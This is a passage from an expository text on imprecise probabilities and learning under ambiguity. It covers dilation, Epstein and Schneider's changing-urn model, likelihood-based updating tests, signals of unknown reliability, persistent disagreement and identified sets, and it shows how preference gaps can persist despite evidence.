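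An agent who follows the unanimity rule loses because of what she does after seeing the coin. If she commits in advance to betting whatever the result, or already owns the bet and keeps what she has whenever she lacks a preference, she loses nothing by seeing it.

Good's principle can also fail for an agent with a single prior if that prior violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Pedersen and Wheeler use an example that Lester Dubins devised. Some process produces a whole number n and sets a flag either up or down. The agent gives each flag position a probability of ½. She gives "flag up and n" a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n, and "flag down and n" a probability of zero for every n. Whatever number she learns, she becomes certain that the flag is up. A bet of 1 unit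 on "down" is therefore worth 0.5 to her now and nothing once she knows the number. If she could take a sure 0.4 instead of the bet, she would pay up to 0.1 not to learn the number. Most theorists respond by requiring countable additivity. Pedersen and Wheeler conclude instead that Good's principle depends on strong assumptions about an agent's beliefs and future choices, and is not a general requirement of rationality.

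### Disagreement across the whole set

Dilation concerns one event. Stewart and Nielsen ask whether an experiment can also be certain to increase the overall disagreement within a set of priors. They measure that disagreement by the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two members. An experiment distends the set if the diameter is larger after every possible result than it was before.

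The agent has a preference gap between a one-unit bet on an event and any sure sum within a certain band. The diameter is the width of the widest such band across all events. Distention therefore guarantees that after the experiment some bet will have a wider band than any bet had before.

Stewart and Nielsen give an example with four states and two priors. The experiment reveals whether the true state is one of the first two.

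| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first prior | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 0.100 |
| Before, second prior | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 3/5 | |
| State is 1 or 2, first prior | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| State is 1 or 2, second prior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | |
| State is 3 or 4, first prior | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 6/7 | 0.107 |
| State is 3 or 4, second prior | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | |

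The distance increases after either result, so the experiment distends the set. At first, the agent has a preference gap between a bet on state 2 and any sure sum between 0.1 and 0.2. If she learns that the state is 1 or 2, the gap covers sums between 0.5 and 0.667 instead. She initially preferred a sure 0.55 to the bet, but now she has no preference between them. Yet no experiment on these four states dilates any event.

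In the envelope example, the coin toss dilates A but leaves the distance between the two priors at 0.8 after either result, because they already differed by that much on the card. These two examples prove that neither dilation nor a growing distance implies the other. Both occur in a third example, where the distance rises from 0.29 to about 0.30 or 0.46, depending on the result, and the range for one event widens from 0.21–0.31 to 0.03–0.33 or 0.03–0.48.

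Overall disagreement can grow or shrink depending on how it is measured. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the priors in the table move closer together after either result.

Earlier writers described dilation as the opposite of the merging of opinions. Stewart and Nielsen reject that description because merging concerns total variation distance, which dilation can leave unchanged. Even distention is compatible with long-run merging. In all three examples, both priors give every state positive probability, so Blackwell and Dubins's condition holds and the priors will merge if suitable evidence keeps arriving.

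More tosses of the fair coin would not be suitable evidence, because they carry no information about the envelope. Suppose instead that, after heads, independent witnesses look at the card, and each is known to report correctly 80 percent of the time whether it is red. Every report of "red" multiplies the odds of a red card by 4, and every report of "not red" divides them by 4. Two reports of "red" move the range for A from 0.1–0.9 to 0.64–0.99, and the agent prefers the bet to the sure 0.4. Two reports of "not red" move it to 0.01–0.36, and she prefers the money. The coin toss opened the gap, and either pair of reports closes it. (A witness of unknown reliability raises a separate problem.)

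### Is dilation a reason to reject sets of probabilities?

Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation is a decisive objection to representing belief by a set of probabilities, and Topey drew a similar conclusion in 2012. White's case reverses the order of learning. One coin is fair, and a second has an unknown bias. Someone tosses both, hides them and truthfully announces that they match. After the announcement, the probability under each prior that the fair coin landed heads equals the probability that prior gave to heads on the second coin. If those probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, the agent's probability for heads on a coin she knows to be fair goes from 0.5 to a range of 0.1–0.9.

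White finds this absurd, because learning that the fair coin matches a coin the agent knows nothing about seems to give her no information about how the fair coin landed. But if every prior must keep the fair coin's probability of heads at ½ after the announcement, every prior must also give the mystery coin a ½ probability of heads, and the agent then has a single probability for it instead of a set.

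James Joyce replied in 2011 that the announcement is highly relevant evidence even to someone with no idea of the second coin's bias, and that treating it as independent of the fair coin is unjustified. Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. They agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair toss are dependent. With a single prior, this dependence would make the announcement relevant to the agent's estimate of the fair coin. With a set of priors, several notions of independence are no longer equivalent, and one event can be relevant to a second without the second being relevant to the first. They therefore think an agent may treat the announcement as irrelevant to her estimate of the fair coin, even though learning how the fair coin landed dilates her estimate of whether the coins match.

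Pedersen and Wheeler support this with a betting game. The agent guesses how her fair coin landed. Whenever her coin matches an opponent's coin, which has a fixed but unknown bias, she wins one euro if she guessed right and loses one if she guessed wrong. If she chooses her guesses by flipping another fair coin, her expected loss is zero whatever the bias. If she uses some other strategy and the opponent knows it, he can pick a bias that bankrupts her. This is a good argument for guessing at random against such an opponent, but a weaker one for believing that heads has a probability of ½, since someone who knew the bias would not believe that. Another drawback is that they need one way of constructing the joint probabilities to keep the fair coin at ½ and a different one to let the probability of a match dilate, whereas prior-by-prior updating uses the same set for both questions.

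Their reply is more convincing when the agent doesn't know how two events are related. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second result may depend on the first in some unknown way, from always matching it to always differing from it. Learning the second result widens the probability of heads on the first from ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1. This range reflects ignorance the agent already had. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation proper when the set of probabilities correctly represents what the agent knows about the relation between the events, and improper when it leaves out some of that knowledge.

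The envelope example has a similar defence, although the agent in it knows exactly how A, the coin and the card are related. After heads, a bet on A is a bet on a red card, and she had a gap between that bet and a sure 0.4 before the toss. After tails, it is a bet on some other card, and she had a gap there too. Anyone who thinks she should keep her preference for the bet after both results must think that all her priors should have put the probability of a red card between 0.4 and 0.6. That is an objection to her initial uncertainty about the envelope, and it would apply without the coin toss.

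In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid or reduce dilation: changing the updating rule and restricting which sets of probabilities are reasonable. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rival updating rule does not help with the envelope, because both priors gave heads a probability of ½, so the rule keeps both. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability avoids dilation by always selecting the most precise estimate available, which conflicts with Bayes' rule.

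Restricting the sets to rule out dilation would exclude an agent who is very unsure about an envelope but certain that a coin is fair, and that combination seems reasonable. Experiments could also still open gaps without dilation. If the agent's priors gave the red card probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, her probability for A would go from 0.5 to a range of 0.6–0.9 after heads and 0.1–0.4 after tails. Neither range contains 0.5, so this is not dilation. But if the alternative to the bet were a sure sum of 0.3, she would prefer the bet before the toss and have a preference gap after tails.

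Another objection appeals to the reflection principle, which says that an agent's present probabilities should match what she expects her later ones to be. The agent with the envelope is certain that her range for A will soon be 0.1–0.9, yet she now puts A at exactly 0.5. Sarah Moss proposes handling such violations with global constraints, which apply to a set of probabilities as a whole. Molinari (2024) compares two versions of reflection for sets in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* and argues that an agent who is certain she will update by Bayes' rule should use the stronger version to defer to her future self.

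Comparing only the ranges exaggerates the conflict with reflection. The range for A is the same after heads as after tails, but the priors that give A a high probability after one result give it a low probability after the other, so the agent does not expect to arrive at one particular state of belief. Her current probabilities conditional on heads are exactly the set she will have if the coin lands heads.

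## Urns that change at every draw: the gap stops shrinking

Repeated tosses of one coin close most belief-based gaps because every toss is evidence about the same fixed bias. If part of the process that generates the evidence changes between observations in a way the agent doesn't understand, her range of probabilities may stop narrowing. Epstein and Schneider's *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007) models such an agent and introduces the model with three examples.

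Every urn in the examples holds five balls, each black or white. A fair coin toss, which the agent doesn't see, decides the color of one ball, the "coin ball", and that color never changes. The examples differ in the other four balls.

- The known urn: two of the four are black and two are white.
- The unknown urn: the four include at least one ball of each color, and the agent knows nothing else about them. She draws from this same urn every time and puts the ball back.
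- The changing urns: a new administrator replaces the four balls before every draw. Administrators know nothing about earlier urns or draws, and their only instruction is to include at least one ball of each color.

Write m for the agent's probability that the coin ball is black and b for the number of black balls she expects among the other four. Her probability that the next ball is black is then

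(m + b)/5.

At the start, m is ½. For the known urn, b is 2, so the probability is 0.5. For the unknown urn and the changing urns, b can be anything from 1 to 3, so the probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

The last two cases differ after one black draw. If the agent updates prior by prior, her range becomes 0.33 to 0.71 for the unknown urn and 0.31 to 0.73 for the changing urns. The range for the unknown urn is slightly narrower than before, because the draw was evidence about all five balls in an urn she will use again. The range for the changing urns is slightly wider. The draw was some evidence about the coin ball, but how much depends on what the first administrator did, and it was no evidence about what the next one will do. Epstein and Schneider argue that people would therefore rather bet on another black ball from the unknown urn than from the changing urns.

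### What she can learn and what she cannot

The agent can learn the whole composition of the unknown urn, as in Marinacci's result for repeated draws from a single urn. With the changing urns, she can learn only the color of the coin ball, the kind of fixed feature that Epstein and Schneider call a parameter.

They represent everything else by a set of likelihoods, each of which states how probable each observation is for each value of the parameter. An ordinary Bayesian has only one likelihood, but the agent facing the changing urns has many. If the coin ball is black, the probability of drawing black is (1 + b)/5, which can be between 0.4 and 0.8. If it is white, the probability is b/5, which can be between 0.2 and 0.6. Every likelihood in the set remains possible at every draw, whatever she has seen.

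Suppose the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. Her range for the next draw is then 0.4 to 0.8, and it stays there forever. This range has the same width as the one she had before she drew any balls. It could not have been narrower in between, because its width is always 0.4 plus one-fifth of the width of her range for m.

She now chooses between a sure 0.6 units of utility and a bet that yields 1 unit if the next ball is black and nothing otherwise. Under the unanimity rule, she has a preference gap before the first draw and still has one after a million draws have convinced her that the coin ball is black. Raising the sure amount to 0.61 doesn't give her a preference at either time.

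At other prices, what she learns about the coin ball can close a gap or open one.

| Sure sum | Before any draws | Coin ball known to be black | Coin ball known to be white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Prefers the bet | Prefers the bet | Gap |
| 0.35 | Gap | Prefers the bet | Gap |
| 0.50 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 0.65 | Gap | Gap | Prefers the sure sum |
| 0.75 | Prefers the sure sum | Gap | Prefers the sure sum |

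The agent in Epstein and Schneider's model ranks options by their worst case, so she has no preference gaps. Once she knows that the coin ball is black, she values the bet at 0.4 and takes the sure 0.6 instead. The gap appears if we keep her sets of priors and likelihoods but replace the worst-case rule with the unanimity rule.

After a million draws, 60 percent of them black, a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for the probability that the next draw is black may seem too wide. Epstein and Schneider defend it by arguing that a stable frequency doesn't prove that the urns are alike, since many sequences of differing urns produce data that no finite sample can tell apart from draws out of a single urn. This seems right for their example, where the administrators have nothing in common except one rule, but it is less convincing for most real sequences. If the agent thinks that administrators tend to fill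 urns in similar ways, their habits are a fixed feature that she could learn, and she should add them to her parameters. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model takes the division between learnable and unlearnable features as given. The permanence of the gap therefore follows from an assumption about what the agent can learn.

### Testing theories against the draws

The agent still has to learn the color of the coin ball, which is harder than it looks. In Epstein and Schneider's model, a theory is a prior over the parameter plus a guess about which likelihood was behind each past draw. The agent keeps a theory if it gives the observed draws at least α times the probability that the best-fitting theory gives them, and she applies Bayes' rule to the theories she keeps.

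The threshold α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the agent keeps only the best-fitting theories. At α = 0 she would keep them all, which is prior-by-prior updating. She repeats the test after every draw, so a theory that failed earlier can pass later. The test applies only to explanations of past draws, and she always uses the whole set of likelihoods for the next draw.

Suppose that three of the first five balls are black. Under one theory, every urn so far had only one black ball among the four replaceable ones. A black draw is then twice as likely if the coin ball is black, so each black draw doubles the odds that it is, while each white draw multiplies them by ¾. After five draws the odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. Under the opposite theory, that every urn had three black balls among the four, the probability is 0.37. With α = 0.001, both theories pass the test.

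If the same pattern continues to 20 draws, 12 of them black, the range for the coin ball widens to between about 0.11 and 0.99. Epstein and Schneider report this widening between 5 and 20 draws for α = 0.001. With more draws, the agent has more evidence to interpret in opposite ways under the two theories, and the sample is still too small for the test to discard many theories. Her range for the next draw also widens, from 0.27–0.76 to 0.22–0.80. Someone who judged by the first 20 draws might conclude that evidence widens her gap.

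Larger samples reverse this. After 50 draws, 30 of them black, the coin ball is more likely to be black than white under every theory that passes the test, and after that its range shrinks towards certainty. The order of the draws also matters. In one sample that Epstein and Schneider plot, a run of mostly black balls narrows the range, and then a single white ball widens it again.

Their Theorem 1 describes the long run for a finite number of parameter values. It assumes that the observed frequencies settle down, although the agent herself need not expect them to. Its main requirement is an identification condition, that one parameter value fits the data strictly better than all the others when each is paired with the likelihoods that make the data most probable. At least one prior must give that value some weight, and any weight above zero must exceed a fixed positive minimum. Then the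 posteriors that pass the test converge uniformly on the best-fitting value, and the agent's range for the next observation converges to the set of likelihoods for that value.

For the changing urns, the identification condition fails only if exactly half of all draws are black. The best fit for a black coin ball gives probability 0.8 to each black draw and 0.6 to each white one, and for a white coin ball these numbers swap. Each black draw therefore multiplies the odds of a black coin ball by 4/3, and each white draw divides them by 4/3. If more than half the draws are black, the agent ends up certain that the coin ball is black.

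Without the test (α = 0), she would never learn even that. If 60 percent of draws were black, the range for the coin ball would approach 0 to 1, and her range for the next draw would approach 0.2 to 0.8.

### Certain of the wrong color

The best-fitting parameter value need not be the true one. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator puts in three black balls. Then 60 percent of draws are black, and the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. The true account predicts this frequency perfectly, but it fits the draws less well than an account in which the coin ball is black and the other four balls included three black ones whenever she drew black and only one whenever she drew white. That account fits better because it matches the urn's contents to each draw after the fact.

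The error closes a gap she should still have. She is sure the range is 0.4 to 0.8, so she prefers the bet to a sure 0.35. But the next administrator could put in a single black ball, and if the coin ball were white, the bet would then be worth only 0.2.

Cheng (2023), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, identifies this as a general weakness of likelihood-based tests. In the leading example, a streaming service wants to know how likely viewers are to enjoy a film. Either every viewer has a 1/3 probability of enjoying it, or each viewer's probability is 3/5 or 1 and may differ from the next viewer's. Suppose the true probability is 1/3. For any three viewers of whom one enjoys the film, the true account gives the data a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. A false account, in which that viewer was certain to enjoy it and the other two had a probability of 3/5, gives the data a higher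 probability of 1 × 2/5 × 2/5, or 0.16.

The advantage is small, but it compounds. Under Epstein and Schneider's test with α = 0.001, the service would discard the truth after about 270 viewers. Its range for the probability that the next viewer enjoys the film would then narrow from [1/3, 1] to [3/5, 1]. A gap between a sure 0.55 and a bet on that viewer enjoying the film would close in favor of the bet, which is really worth 0.33.

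Cheng proposes keeping an account of the data if the average probability it gave to an outcome is close to how often that outcome occurred. By the law of large numbers, this method almost surely keeps the true account once there is enough data. Applied to the changing urns, it would leave both coin-ball colors possible if 60 percent of draws were black, since urns with a white coin ball can produce that frequency, and it would rule out a white coin ball if 70 percent were black. The agent would avoid false certainty, but at 60 percent her probability range for the next draw would stay at 0.2 to 0.8.

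Cheng also analyzes a coin model, adapted from Walley, in which each toss has its own unknown influence. A parameter common to all tosses supplies a share 1 − δ of the probability of heads, and the toss's own influence supplies the remaining δ. Under Cheng's method, the prediction for the next toss settles into a range from δ below the observed frequency to δ above it. With δ = 0.1 and heads on 60 percent of tosses, the range stays at 0.5 to 0.7, and the gap at 0.55 also persists. So lasting gaps of this sort don't depend on Epstein and Schneider's particular test.

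Learning theorists have studied a related problem without probabilities. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a hypothesis may allow several outcomes, and the learner may predict several at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the outcome that occurs and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Even a learner who knew the true hypothesis might have to keep predicting sets, much as the agent who knows the coin ball's color keeps a range. The usual way to handle partial models is to prepare for the worst case, which ties the treatment of ambiguity closely to the choice of reward function. *Ambiguous Online Learning* aims for a learning method that avoids this tie. The unanimity rule likewise keeps the set of priors separate from the utilities.

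### How much of a gap is permanent?

Epstein and Schneider apply their model to an investor who is learning about the equity premium, the extra return that stocks earn over a safe asset. She thinks the average monthly return has a fixed part that she can learn and a changing part that she can't. The changing part may add or subtract up to 0.1 percentage points a month, so her range for the yearly premium never narrows below 2.4 percentage points.

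If her planning horizon is short, she guards against the worst case by holding no stocks as long as the range includes zero. An investor with the same range who followed the unanimity rule would have a preference gap about whether to buy a small amount of stock.

The permanent part of the range is much smaller than the part that learning could remove. Epstein and Schneider use US stock returns from 1926 to 2004 and, in one version, a threshold that corresponds to a 5 percent significance test. After those 79 years, the learnable part still adds about 4.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate, while the unlearnable part adds 1.2. The learnable part shrinks with the square root of the number of months, so it would take about 960 years of data to make the two parts equal.

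### Signals of unknown quality

Evidence can also leave a gap open when the agent doesn't know how reliable the evidence is. For example, an envelope holds a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Fifty witnesses look at the card, and 35 report that it is red. The witnesses are equally reliable, but the agent knows only that each is right with some probability between 50 and 100 percent.

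If she updates separately for each possible reliability, her range for a red card runs from 0.5 to nearly 1. The probability stays at 0.5 if the reports are 50 percent reliable, because they then carry no information, but the card is almost certainly red if they are highly reliable. She has a gap between a bet on red and a sure 0.6, and 5,000 witnesses who split in the same proportion would leave the range unchanged.

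This is strange, because a 35–15 split is evidence that the witnesses aren't guessing. Epstein and Schneider's test uses that evidence. With α = 0.05 it discards 50 percent reliability, and the range narrows to between about 0.9 and 1, so the gap closes. The witnesses' reliability stays the same throughout, so the agent can learn it, but not if she updates each account separately.

Reliability may also vary from one signal to the next. Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study an agent who estimates an unknown quantity from many signals of ambiguous precision. She updates each of her priors separately and judges her estimates by the worst case. In the limit she still has an interval of possible values, and each posterior in her set puts probability one on a different value in that interval.

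An example with measurements shows how this can happen. Suppose that each measurement is right on average and has a normally distributed error, but the agent knows only that the error's standard deviation is between 1 and 2. Bayes' rule weights a measurement by the inverse of its variance, so one with a standard deviation of 1 counts four times as much as one with a standard deviation of 2. Assuming that the high readings were the precise ones therefore gives an estimate that is too high, and assuming that the low readings were gives one that is too low. If the standard deviation is really always 1, the limiting estimates fill an interval that extends 0.55 on either side of the true value.

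Now suppose the agent can choose between a contract that pays this unknown quantity, in units of utility, and a sure sum. She has a preference gap whenever the sum is within 0.55 of the true value. More measurements narrow each posterior but do not bring them together.

The midpoint of the interval is correct in this example because the errors are symmetric. Reshidi and colleagues find that, in general, the agent's limiting estimate is wrong, and even a small amount of ambiguity about precision may lead to a large error. They also describe an econometrician who learns by observing other people's actions and may overreact or underreact to what those actions reveal.

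Yet the measurements are enough to find the true value, because each is right on average and so their plain average converges on it. Cheng uses this to show that, for normally distributed signals, an agent who keeps only values close to the sample average can make her remaining range as narrow as she likes. The likelihood-ratio test would work here too, since the accounts at the ends of the interval assume that precision lined up with the results by coincidence. The gap here comes from how the agent updates, whereas with the changing urns no rule for interpreting past draws could tell her what the next administrator will do.

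### When the source is an adversary

Prior-by-prior updating can make even a tiny initial ambiguity grow. Suppose each of an agent's priors puts 99 percent of its weight on the hypothesis that a coin is fair and the remaining 1 percent on any hypothesis at all about the sequence of tosses. Before the first toss, her probability of heads ranges from 0.495 to 0.505. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of only about 1 in 1,000 if the coin is fair, but some hypothesis in the set gives it probability 1. After ten tosses, her probability of heads on the next one therefore ranges from 0.04 to 0.96.

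*Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for a related way of modeling beliefs. Ambiguity increases with learning under three of the updating rules it considers, including full Bayesian updating, which is the counterpart of prior-by-prior updating. Under a fourth rule, from Sarin and Wakker, learning is consistent, but this result doesn't apply to anyone who still shows an attitude to ambiguity after one round of updating.

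A different response is to choose a rule for interpreting evidence before seeing any. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) considers an agent who must judge which of two states is true from n signals of unknown precision. She commits to a rule that turns every possible sample into a single belief. Her regret measures how far this belief is from the one she would hold if she knew the precision, and she picks the rule that minimizes expected regret against an adversary who controls the precision. With one signal and a starting probability of ½, the adversary randomizes equally between a perfect signal and pure noise, and the agent's best reply is to assign probability ¾ to the state the signal indicates.

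As n grows, the adversary does best by choosing signals whose informativeness falls in proportion to 1/√n. This offsets the larger sample, so the agent's expected regret stays above zero even with unlimited data. If the source is instead fixed and even slightly informative, an agent using the same rule eventually learns the truth, but slowly. The error shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n) for some constant C, whereas it would shrink exponentially in n if the agent knew the precision. In large samples the cautious agent always infers too little from the evidence.

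Che and colleagues point out that if their agent instead minimized regret separately for each sample after seeing it, more data would not reduce her worst-case regret. As with the 50 witnesses, she would have to consider afresh, whatever the sample, that the signals might be noise. Their agent has no belief-based gaps because she has a single belief after each sample, but she has that single belief because she committed to a rule, and the evidence alone would not have removed the gaps.

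### Agreeing about the signals but not about the state

A tiny amount of uncertainty about what signals mean can also prevent two ordinary Bayesian priors from converging. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people, each with a single prior, who see the same signals. Their result also applies to one agent who holds both priors.

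Suppose the state is A or B and each signal is a or b. One person gives A a prior probability of 1/3 and another gives it 2/3. In the standard model, both people are certain how often a occurs in each state, so the long-run frequency reveals the state and they come to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this certainty slightly. Suppose the first person is almost sure that the frequency of a in state A is between 0.695 and 0.705, and the second is almost sure that it is between 0.715 and 0.725. Each expects b to be as frequent in state B as a is in state A. Each also assigns a very small probability to the signals being uninformative, in which case the frequency could be anything.

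If the long-run frequency of a is 0.72, the probability of A under the second prior rises to almost 1. Under the first prior, that frequency was very improbable in either state, so the signals are treated as uninformative and the probability of A stays at 1/3. The agent's range for A therefore widens from between 1/3 and 2/3 to between 1/3 and almost 1, and her gap between a bet on A and a sure 0.5 never closes.

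In this example, the two people's beliefs differ by at least 1/3 in the limit, whatever frequency they observe. Each person starts out nearly certain that they will identify the state and that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any standard model can be changed, by adding as little uncertainty as one likes, so that a substantial disagreement remains.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions. Both priors allow every frequency, so the probabilities they give for the next signal being *a* converge. In the long run, the agent's preference gap disappears for bets on signals but remains for bets on the state.

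Acemoglu and colleagues answer the objection that more a signals should always count in favor of A with the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. A department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers there would impress her more than three, but 2,000 would make her doubt the chair's claim. The example is a good defence of letting an agent question her own model, but it does not show that her doubts will usually keep a gap open. Further results from Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that whether they do depends on details that would be hard to check. In their main family of examples, disagreement survives if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and disappears if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution.

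They also show that when the added uncertainty is small enough, the two priors can stay close for a long time before they separate. In small samples, the relaxed model and the standard one imply almost the same choices, and only a very large sample can distinguish a frequency of 0.70 from one of 0.72. An agent's gap might therefore close, stay closed through years of evidence and then reopen.

### Which rule people seem to follow

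Ngangoue (2021), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, tested how people update by giving subjects information about an asset with an ambiguous distribution of payoffs and asking at what prices they would buy and sell it. The prices of 54 percent of subjects were consistent with full Bayesian updating. Another 35 percent behaved like maximum-likelihood updaters, who keep only the priors that best fit the evidence. If these people were undecided at the start, the same news could leave the majority with a gap and close it for many of the others.

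The prices are not direct evidence of preference gaps. An agent with a gap may refuse both to buy and to sell at prices within some range, but an agent with complete preferences who guards against the worst case may do the same.

Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, allowed for the possibility that many subjects have only one prior. They estimated that most people learn as ordinary Bayesians, both when the odds are ambiguous and when a known lottery sets the odds. The next most common type used multiple priors only under ambiguity. If that is right, most of their subjects had no belief-based gap for evidence to close.

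*Learning under ambiguity* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how many draws subjects saw before choosing and measured their beliefs separately from their attitudes to ambiguity. Seeing more draws moved those attitudes towards neutrality. In small samples, this shift affected preferences about as much as subjects' departures from Bayes' rule did. When ambiguity seems to fade as evidence arrives, part of the reason may therefore be a shift in attitudes to ambiguity, a change that none of the updating rules describes.

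## Evidence that is silent on the question

The agent who drew from the changing urns could not learn what the next administrator would do. A belief-based gap can be permanent even when nothing changes between observations and the agent knows exactly how her data arise. This can happen simply because the data depend on one quantity and her choice depends on another.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, describes an official who must decide whether to adopt a policy in one population after seeing a study of a different one. She considers it equally likely that the policy's effect in the study population is −2 or 2. The effect in the target population is within 1 of the study effect, and she knows nothing more about the difference. The target effect is therefore between 1 and 3 if the study effect is 2, and between −3 and −1 if it is −2. Her set of priors contains every distribution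 that gives each of these intervals a probability of ½.

If m is the study effect she expects given the results so far, her priors put the expected effect in the target population anywhere from m − 1 to m + 1. Before the study, m is 0, so the range is −1 to 1. If the study reports the right sign with probability p, a favorable result raises m to 4p − 2. The range becomes 0 to 2 when p is 0.75, and 1 to 3 when the data are perfect. The study moves the range but can't narrow it, because its width is always 2.

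Suppose that adopting the policy has a cost, in the same units as its effect.

| Cost | Before the study | After a perfect favorable study | After a perfect unfavorable study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gap | Prefers to adopt | Prefers not to adopt |
| 2 | Prefers not to adopt | Gap | Prefers not to adopt |

At a cost of 0.5, perfect data close the gap whatever the result. At any cost between 1 and 3, a favorable study opens one. At a cost of 2, for example, the policy's net benefit is then between −1 and 1, and cutting the cost to 1.9 would not settle the choice. Further study of the same population cannot close this gap, because the official already knows the effect there exactly. She needs a different kind of evidence, such as a trial in the target population. If she had been 90 percent sure of a favorable result before the study, her range would have started at 0.6 to 2.6, so at a cost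 of 2 she would have had the gap both before and after it.

### Identified sets

The interval from 1 to 3 is an example of an identified set, a set of parameter values that all give every possible observation the same probability, so collecting more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Such sets can arise from missing data, mismeasured data, or doubts about whether a result applies to other populations. They can also arise when an observer tries to infer people's values from their behavior alone, if people with different values would behave identically.

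Bayes' rule cannot shift probability within an identified set. If θ and θ′ are two values in it and y is the data, then

π(θ | y) / π(θ′ | y) = [π(θ) / π(θ′)] × [ℓ(y | θ) / ℓ(y | θ′)] = π(θ) / π(θ′),

because the two likelihoods are equal. Whatever odds a prior gave to 1.2 against 2.8, it still gives them after the study.

As Lim recounts, Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa (2021) used this fact to divide a prior into what they call revisable and unrevisable parts. The revisable part, which data change, is the distribution over identified sets, here the ½ on each interval. The unrevisable part is the distribution within each set. They recommend a single prior for the revisable part and every possible distribution for the unrevisable part, which is how the official's set is built.

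The rival updating rules can't close the official's gap either. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and Epstein and Schneider's test both discard priors that fit the data badly, but all of her priors give the data the same probability, so both keep the whole set. Lim points out that putting a second-order probability distribution over the priors would not help, since the data would leave that distribution unchanged too. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' example, the persistence of the gap is consistent with the merging of opinions, because her priors agree about the data and disagree only about the target population.

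An official with a single prior would have no gap, but her choice could rest permanently on an assumption she cannot check. If she spreads her probability evenly within each interval, she values the policy at 2 after a perfect study with a favorable result, and adopts it at a cost of 1.9. If she had put slightly more weight on the lower values, she would have rejected it.

The official could also take an intermediate position, such as putting 90 percent of the weight within each interval on the even distribution and leaving the other 10 percent completely open, a method known as ε-contamination. After a perfect favorable study, her range would be 1.9 to 2.1, so she would have a gap only at costs between those figures. That gap would also be permanent, and its size would depend entirely on how much she left open at the start.

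### When better data enlarge the set

A single prior always equals the average of its possible updates, weighted by the probability of each result. Lim asks when a set of priors has the same property. The average of the updated sets contains every weighted average that can be formed by choosing one updated distribution for each possible result. If this average is exactly the original set, the original set satisfies what Lim calls Aumann plausibility.

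The official's range for the expected effect is 4p − 3 to 4p − 1 after a favorable result and 1 − 4p to 3 − 4p after an unfavorable one. The two results are equally likely, so the average of the two ranges is −1 to 1, her original range, for every p.

Lim's main theorem concerns identified sets, whose members all give the data the same probabilities. Under some technical conditions, the average of the updated sets of beliefs equals the original set exactly when all the priors share one distribution over the identified sets and the choice of distribution within one identified set does not restrict the choice within another.

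The second requirement fails if the official adds the seemingly harmless belief that the policy's expected effect in the target population is zero. This amounts to thinking that the differences between the two populations cancel out on average. Each of her priors must then balance the two intervals. If the expected effect under a prior is 3 in the favorable case, it must be −3 in the unfavorable case, and if it is 1 in the first, it must be −1 in the second. Effects, whether positive or negative, are therefore stronger in the target population under some priors and weaker under others.

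| Accuracy p | Before the study | After a favorable result | After an unfavorable result | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 | −3 to −1 | −1 to 1 |

Before the study, all her priors give an expected effect of zero, so she has no gap at any cost. After a favorable result, she has a gap over a range of costs, which is twice as wide with perfect data as with data that are 75 percent accurate. As with the fair coin and the envelope, the gap appears because a disagreement that used to cancel out no longer does.

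Lim studies officials who choose by the worst case and so have no gaps. For them, always adopting a free policy is worth 0 before the study. If they take the worst case separately after each result, the policy's average value is −(2p − 1), which falls as the data get better. Lim concludes that judging by the worst case after seeing the data is justified only for sets that meet the theorem's condition. For those sets, if the experiments reveal nothing within the identified sets, a more informative experiment is never worth less than a less informative one, so the official has no reason to pay to avoid a study.

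This is a good argument against one way of choosing but a weak one against the belief that extrapolation errors cancel out, which many people who read studies probably hold.

### A set that contains every prior

In the official's case, the data carry no information about the quantity that matters. But even when data are informative, as coin tosses are about a coin's bias, an agent may be unable to learn from them if her set of priors is too broad. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses an example from James Joyce in which an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and therefore allows every prior over it. After she sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, her probability for heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1, as it did before. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

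Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, gives a short proof. In the notation used earlier for the coin, it has three steps:

1. A prior that starts with a probability t of heads, and carries as much weight as s earlier tosses, gives heads a probability of (k + st)/(n + s) after k heads in n tosses.
2. For any fixed k and n, this approaches t as s grows.
3. The set contains such a prior for every t between 0 and 1 and every s, however large, so after any finite run the range still covers everything between 0 and 1.

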